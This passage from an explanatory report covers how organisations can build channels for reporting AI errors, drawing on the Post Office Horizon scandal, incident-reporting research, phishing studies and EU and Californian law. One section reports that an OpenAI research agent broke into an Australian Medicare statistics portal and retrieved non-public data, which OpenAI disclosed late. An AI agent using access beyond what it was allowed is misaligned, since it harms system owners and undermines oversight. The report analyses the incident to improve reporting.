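Fear and futility probably keep some employees from reporting AI errors too, but the evidence is thin. The best-matched figures come from a 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It questioned 2,400 executives and employees at large British organisations. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* gives these results:

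| Group | What they told Writer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Had seen AI at work produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output | 28% |
| Employees | Didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour, for fear of retaliation | About 30% |
| Executives | Believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI | 90% |
| Executives | Weren't confident they could quickly shut down an AI agent that was causing damage | More than a third |

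The first two figures describe all employees, and somebody can feel unsafe and still report a problem, so we can't conclude that 30% of the people who saw a dangerous output kept quiet. The gap between employees and executives is more interesting, although they answered different questions. Executives who are sure that people would speak up may take a lack of complaints as good news. Judging by the last figure, even a report that reaches the top may not lead to a quick stop.

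A 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne is more independent, though KPMG also sells advice on AI. It found that 57% of employees concealed their use of AI and 56% had made mistakes because of it, according to UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026). Employees who conceal their use of AI often end up concealing its errors too. For example, an employee who used a banned chatbot to draft a letter can't report that the chatbot invented a policy without admitting she used it. In Writer's survey, 16% of employees said they were using AI that their employer had explicitly banned.

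Research on silence in general has found something similar. According to UNLEASH, Morrison, See and Pan found that people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, but less so if they thought the listener was open to hearing them. This suggests that an employee's immediate manager matters more than the company's official policy.

Underreporting also distorts the figures managers use to decide whether a system is safe. Suppose two offices use the same AI system, and in each it makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, of which staff notice 100. Staff in the first office report 80% of the errors they notice and staff in the second report 10%, so the first office records 80 errors and the second records 10. A manager who compares these totals would think the system works eight times better in the second office, and might ask the first office to copy it.

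Hospitals have collected incident reports for much longer than companies have used AI, and they still have this problem. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* summarizes the inquiry's finding that one hospital's reporting systems were not fit for purpose. Staff did not record some sudden deteriorations in babies' conditions and graded deaths as less serious than they should have, so the board lacked the information it needed. This was one hospital in extreme circumstances, and the findings don't give the share of incidents that staff normally fail to report. But a reporting form evidently doesn't ensure that the people in charge learn of serious events.

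### Journalists, auditors and courts

Someone could reasonably conclude from this that relying on individuals at all is a mistake. If a person can't see the pattern, can't obtain the records and is afraid to complain, an organisation should disclose its system's faults to people who don't have those problems. Auditors can compare thousands of cases, journalists can put victims in touch with each other, and courts can order the organisation to hand over documents.

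Both scandals support this view. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and by September others had formed an action group. Once people could see that strangers had the same unexplained losses, it became much harder to believe each was a thief. Eventually 555 sub-postmasters sued together. In 2019, after hearing evidence from computing experts on both sides, Fraser ruled that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects. In Australia, The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* page credits community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid with winning a remedy for Robodebt's victims.

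But disclosure to experts was slow. More than ten years passed between Computer Weekly's first article and the judgment in December 2019, and Parliament did not quash the convictions until May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The money could not undo the prison sentences or bankruptcies, and some victims had killed themselves.

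Experts can also fail for the same reasons as individuals. If they depend on the organisation for money or information, they can get wrong answers even when they know what to ask. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that had been investigating Horizon. It then spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving their case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Australian Ombudsman was a public watchdog, but officials withheld the most important document from it.

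The two scandals may make expert scrutiny look better than it is. They are well known because journalists and courts eventually succeeded. If an automated system wrongly charged people for years and no reporter took an interest, it wouldn't appear in any list of cases.

The experts also needed the individuals. Computer Weekly needed sub-postmasters who were certain they hadn't taken the money and were willing to say so under their own names. The lawyers needed claimants who had kept their papers. A customer who disputes a decision may lose her own case and still supply the example that lets an auditor find the fault. Disclosure therefore works better when it reaches both experts and individuals, provided each group learns what the other has found.

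The experts' findings about Horizon were slow to reach the Post Office's sub-postmasters. Computer Weekly's *Subpostmasters still in the dark about live Horizon errors* reports that months after the High Court had criticised the Post Office's handling of Horizon's errors, the Post Office still wasn't telling sub-postmasters about all the faults it knew of, and they still had trouble getting through to the helpline. In a later YouGov survey, reported in Grampian Online's *Most subpostmasters say Horizon IT system still causing shortfalls*, 48% of sub-postmasters were dissatisfied with how shortfalls were resolved. Some of those shortfalls may have been ordinary counting mistakes. But without a current list of known faults, a sub-postmaster with an unexplained loss still had to phone other branches to ask whether it had happened to them, as Castleton did in 2004.

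## How should a channel for reporting AI anomalies be built?

A good reporting channel quickly passes a doubt about an AI system to somebody who can investigate it and stop the system. The organisation then corrects the affected people's cases and tells the person who raised the doubt what it found. Sub-postmasters who phoned Horizon's helpline rarely got any of this.

The channel should cover every anomaly, meaning any output or action that departs from what the system should do, whether or not it caused harm. That includes near misses, which are anomalies someone caught before they did harm.

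Other industries have run such channels for decades. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed nine of them, in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe the systems along seven dimensions, each a choice for the designer. Their paper covers national systems and is meant for American policymakers, so applying the list to one company is an extrapolation. The last column is a proposal for the invented insurer with the water-damage tool.

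| Dimension | Options | What the insurer could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from faults, or holding somebody responsible | Learning, with a separate channel for misconduct |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Staff and customers report to a small team outside the claims department |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All of them on one form, with signs of tampering going straight to the security team |
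| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm | All stages |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for doubts, mandatory for managers who learn of harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing information, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | A reply to the reporter, corrections for customers and a list of known faults for staff |

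### The button and the form

Suppose a handler at the insurer opens a claim for a rotten kitchen floor, but the tool's reasons mention a bathroom ceiling. The tool may have mixed up two customers' files. If she has to find an email address and describe the problem from scratch, she will probably just fix the claim, and nobody will look for the other customer. With a button beside the recommendation, she can report the problem in seconds.

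Even specialists have trouble finding the right place to report a problem. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI* and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels, including those run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the systems surveyed, it was often unclear which problems a channel accepted, forms collected inconsistent information, recipients rarely shared reports with others who needed them, and few forms gave guidance on illegal material.

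Customers need a button too, in the chat window and in the letter announcing a decision, and it should lead to the company they deal with. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers took problems with products to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26%, and to a government agency 10%. The insurer therefore can't leave complaints about its tool to the tool's developer.

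One form can serve everybody if the people who receive the reports forward each one to whoever should handle it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of railway accidents, pollution and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the responsible agency, so callers don't have to know which agency that is.

The software should record as much as it can without the reporter's help. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it, but most forms collect only the model's name. For the kitchen floor claim, the software could save the recommendation and its reasons, the documents the tool had read, the version, the time and the claim number. For an agent, it should also save the list of actions somewhere the agent can't write to. These records will often contain medical or financial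 details, so only the people who investigate reports should be able to open them.

The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields. A long form gives investigators more information but discourages people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues built their own form, FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead, because possessing or submitting such material may be a crime, even as evidence.

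FLARE-AI can also send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases, which would help if the insurer's supplier had sold the same faulty tool to others. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

The insurer could manage with the first two questions and one line for what seems wrong. It should keep ordinary, known errors off the form. The tool is wrong on about 6% of claims, so a team of 50 handlers who get 40 recommendations each a day would receive about 120 wrong ones. When a handler overrules the tool, the software can count the error and let her choose a reason with one click, which leaves the form for things she can't explain.

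### What employees did with a report button

The best evidence that employees will use a report button comes from the 15-month phishing study by Lain and colleagues. The company they studied gave the 14,733 participants and about 6,300 other employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious emails, and sent each participant eight simulated phishing emails.

About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers found no significant decline in reporting over the 15 months. They estimate that if a real campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that one of those reports would very likely arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is somewhat optimistic, because if each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that fast, the chance of at least one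 is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

The researchers put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures apparently include the simulated emails, which made up most of the reports. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or newsletters. At most 18% concerned anything more serious, so a manager can expect fewer than two-thirds of such reports to be right.

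The workload was still small because a commercial filter assessed the reports first. IT staff had to judge only 689 of the 7,191 reports, or about one and a half a day. In the last five months, the reports would have exposed 252 large phishing campaigns soon after they began.

Employees with ordinary office jobs reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while those who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%. A claims handler who works in one program all day may be closer to the second group.

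A channel for reporting AI anomalies would probably work less well than one for reporting suspicious emails. If 100 people receive an email and each has only a 7.6% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly will, but an automated decision may reach just one employee and one customer. A filter can also check many emails automatically, whereas somebody usually has to open the file to check a refused insurance claim.

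Repeated faults are easier to catch. If a fault affects ten cases, each seen by a different person with a 30% chance of reporting it, there is a 97% chance that at least one person will report it.

### How much one report should count

Most reports will be false alarms when anomalies are rare, even if users seldom make mistakes. Suppose one output in 1,000 is anomalous. Users report 30% of the anomalies they see and 0.3% of the normal outputs. This is what happens with a million outputs, each seen by one user:

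| Output | Number | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 1,000 | 300 |
| Normal | 999,000 | 2,997 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,297 |

A reported output therefore has about a 9% chance of being a real anomaly (300 out of 3,297). If each report takes five minutes to check, the insurer would spend about 55 minutes for each anomaly it found.

Now suppose a second user, such as the customer, sees the same output and reports it independently. Both users would report 90 of the anomalies (1,000 × 0.3²) and about nine of the normal outputs (999,000 × 0.003²). The chance of a real anomaly is now about 91%, or 90 out of 99. In terms of odds:

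odds after *n* independent reports = (1 / 999) × (0.3 / 0.003)ⁿ

Each report multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 100. But the insurer shouldn't wait for a second report, because two users who see the same anomaly would both report it only 9% of the time. If the second user saw the output and didn't report it, the chance of an anomaly falls only from 9% to about 7%, since most people who see an anomaly don't report it.

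The jump to 91% depends on the two reports being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second user simply copies the first, and otherwise she judges for herself. Her report then multiplies the odds by about 3.6 instead of 100:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.003) ≈ 3.6

The chance of a real anomaly is now about 27%. If she always copied the first user, the chance would stay at 9%, even with 50 such reports.

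People can make the same mistake independently. If the insurer changes its policy and the tool correctly starts refusing claims it used to accept, dozens of handlers may report it in one morning. People can also influence each other, so the form should ask whether somebody else mentioned the problem, and the software shouldn't show earlier reports until the user has submitted their own. Investigators should still group reports that involve the same tool version or document type to decide where to look, but they have to check the files to know whether anything is wrong.

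### From the first report to the last letter

A 9% chance that customers' files have been mixed up can justify pausing the tool. Suppose an hour's pause costs the insurer €500 in delays, while a mix-up would do €20,000 of damage in that hour. The pause prevents an expected loss of about €1,800 (9% of €20,000), so the duty manager should pause the tool on the first report of a mix-up. A report of a misspelled street name wouldn't justify a pause.

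The insurer could handle the report about the bathroom ceiling as follows. The deadlines are invented, but someone has to set real ones, or each person may assume that the next step can wait.

| Deadline | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Claims handler | Reports the problem and puts the claim on hold |
| 15 minutes | Triage officer | Looks for similar reports and calls the duty manager if customers are at risk |
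| 1 hour | Duty manager | Decides whether to suspend the tool |
| 1 day | Triage officer | Tells the handler what the team has found so far |
| 1 week | Head of claims | Finds and corrects other affected claims, and writes to the customers |
| After the repair | Triage officer | Tells the handler the outcome and updates the brief for all handlers |

The insurer has to search for other affected customers itself, because most people with a refused claim never appeal. The letter to each customer should explain what went wrong, what the insurer has corrected and who to call if something is still wrong.

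The replies the handler gets probably also affect whether she reports the next problem. In the phishing study, people who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than people who didn't get this feedback. The comparison slightly favours feedback because the group without it included people who had reported only harmless emails, but the group sizes suggest that there were few of them. A handler who raised a false alarm should get a reply too, explaining why the output was correct.

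### How the Medicare warning travelled

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

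| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
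| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

No one reported the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal when it happened. OpenAI found it later in a review of billions of agent runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it. A report button doesn't help if nobody sees what an agent is doing, so organisations also need automatic monitoring.

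OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. It may have needed some of that time to establish what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Wei and Heim suggest this kind of phased reporting for severe incidents.

OpenAI also sent the warning to the wrong place. It went to an address for security tips from the public instead of the agency's round-the-clock security centre. Staff checked that address once a day, so nobody saw the warning for nearly 36 hours. The email described the problem as a "security vulnerability", and staff first checked whether the vulnerability was real, which was sensible because anyone can claim to write for OpenAI. But the email also disclosed that a model had already used the vulnerability to read internal files. If the first line had said whether an incident had already happened, as on the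 FLARE-AI form, staff might have treated the warning as urgent sooner.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency told the government's cyber security centre on 15 September, the day it confirmed the vulnerability. A better address for reports would have saved a day or two, and faster escalation inside the government would have saved perhaps a week, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

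The delay may have done little damage, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records and the Prime Minister said there was no sign of a wider breach. But the portal remained vulnerable during that time, and the people responsible for it didn't know. A company whose agents can reach outside systems should set a deadline for warning the owners of those systems, counted from when it first suspects a breach. It should also phone a person if nobody acknowledges the warning within hours.

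### What aviation offers the people who report

Employees are more willing to report their own mistakes if the report can't be used against them. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), handed the system to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

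Two million reports show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that other sources had missed. But an independent operator does not guarantee that companies will take part. A similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

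Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work across the AI industry, where developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. A single company has an easier task because it doesn't need its competitors to take part. The insurer's equivalent of NASA would be a small team that doesn't answer to the claims department or to the managers who bought the tool.

That team shouldn't also be responsible for discipline. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, because people won't volunteer information that could get them fined. The insurer could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, with stated exceptions such as fraud. It would still need a separate way to investigate a manager who knowingly kept a faulty tool running.

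Reports should also stay out of performance reviews. Employees will report less if managers hold reports against them, and they will report trivial things if managers reward the number of reports. In the phishing study, only 6% of the employees who fell for a simulated email and didn't see the training page reported it immediately, although the button let them add that they had clicked. Many probably hadn't realised their mistake, but some may have been embarrassed or afraid.

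The insurer can find out how many anomalies go unreported by planting harmless ones and counting how many its staff report, as the company did with its simulated emails. The resulting reporting rate is also an input to the triage calculation.

Near misses deserve as much attention as harm because they are usually far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If an agent proposes paying a fraudster and an employee stops it, nobody loses money, but the next employee may not notice a similar proposal. The company would learn nothing from the first attempt if its reporting form covered only losses.

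### Anonymity and retaliation

Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report anonymously. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim name fear of identification and reprisal as a main reason individuals don't report, and note that some people remain afraid even when a system is anonymous. But investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter what she saw.

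Anonymous reports at work can often be traced, because the details that make a report useful also reveal who made it. If only one handler dealt with the kitchen claim, for example, the claim number identifies her. For reports about specific claims, the insurer should therefore promise confidentiality, and it can keep that promise by removing names and claim numbers before the triage team shares a report with managers. It can offer anonymity for more general concerns, such as pressure to approve outputs without reading them. A private code would let an anonymous reporter read and answer the team's questions.

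Legal protection can encourage reporting too. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But such secrecy could harm victims. A sub-postmaster, for example, needed the record of known faults to defend herself. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the reporter's identity but not the facts about the fault.

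An employee with a serious concern may have good reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43% to 57% suffered career damage. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Only 13% sought anonymity. The sample came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so these figures are no basis for estimating how likely a claims handler is to suffer for reporting a mixed-up file. Such lists would rarely include people whose employer quietly fixed the problem or people who stayed anonymous.

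Beri and Baker designed their recommendations for a government office that would take reports about the whole AI industry. The recommendations include a ban on retaliation, anonymous reporting, advice for people unsure whether they have a case, a share of any fine as a reward, and enough staff to read the reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say its whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 employees, which would mean at least 500 tips per employee, or about two every working day.

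An insurer needs enough people to answer reports, but it doesn't need to pay rewards for submitting them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that an independent body investigate the causes of significant AI incidents. A company could similarly bring in outside investigators whenever a report implicates the people who run its reporting channel.

### Legal routes in the EU and California

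The organisation may ignore an internal report, so the form should also list the outside authorities that staff and customers can turn to. In the EU, the AI Act provides several routes for different groups of people.

| Article | Who it is for | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A duty to report serious incidents to the national authority | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably with little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 |
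| 85 | Anyone, including customers | A right to complain to the national authority about a suspected breach of the Act | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 87 | People who learn of a suspected breach through their work | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive | Since 2 August 2026 |

Serious incidents under Article 73 include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and less for the most urgent kinds. It can send an incomplete report first. Once Article 26 applies, a deployer such as the insurer must also tell the provider and the authority about serious incidents it discovers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents since August 2025.

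A customer whose claim the tool wrongly refused can complain under Article 85 only if she has grounds to think that somebody broke the Act, and a wrong decision isn't necessarily a breach. Her complaint may lead to an investigation but doesn't reopen her claim, so she should also use her right to a review under the GDPR where it applies.

The whistleblower directive protects employees who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Riesco points out in *Strengthening Internal Reporting Channels for AI Whistleblowers* that private organisations with 50 or more employees typically already need an internal channel, and should make sure it can handle reports about the AI Act. Under the directive, the organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Those deadlines may suit a misconduct investigation, but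 are far too slow when a tool is wrongly refusing claims today. The insurer therefore needs both the quick button and the formal channel.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that develop the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can report such incidents too. The largest developers must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and send those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. The law bans retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

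SB 53 wouldn't help the claims handler, because her employer uses AI but doesn't develop it. The law might not have sped up the Medicare warning either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a report to California would not in itself have alerted Services Australia that an agent had been inside its portal.
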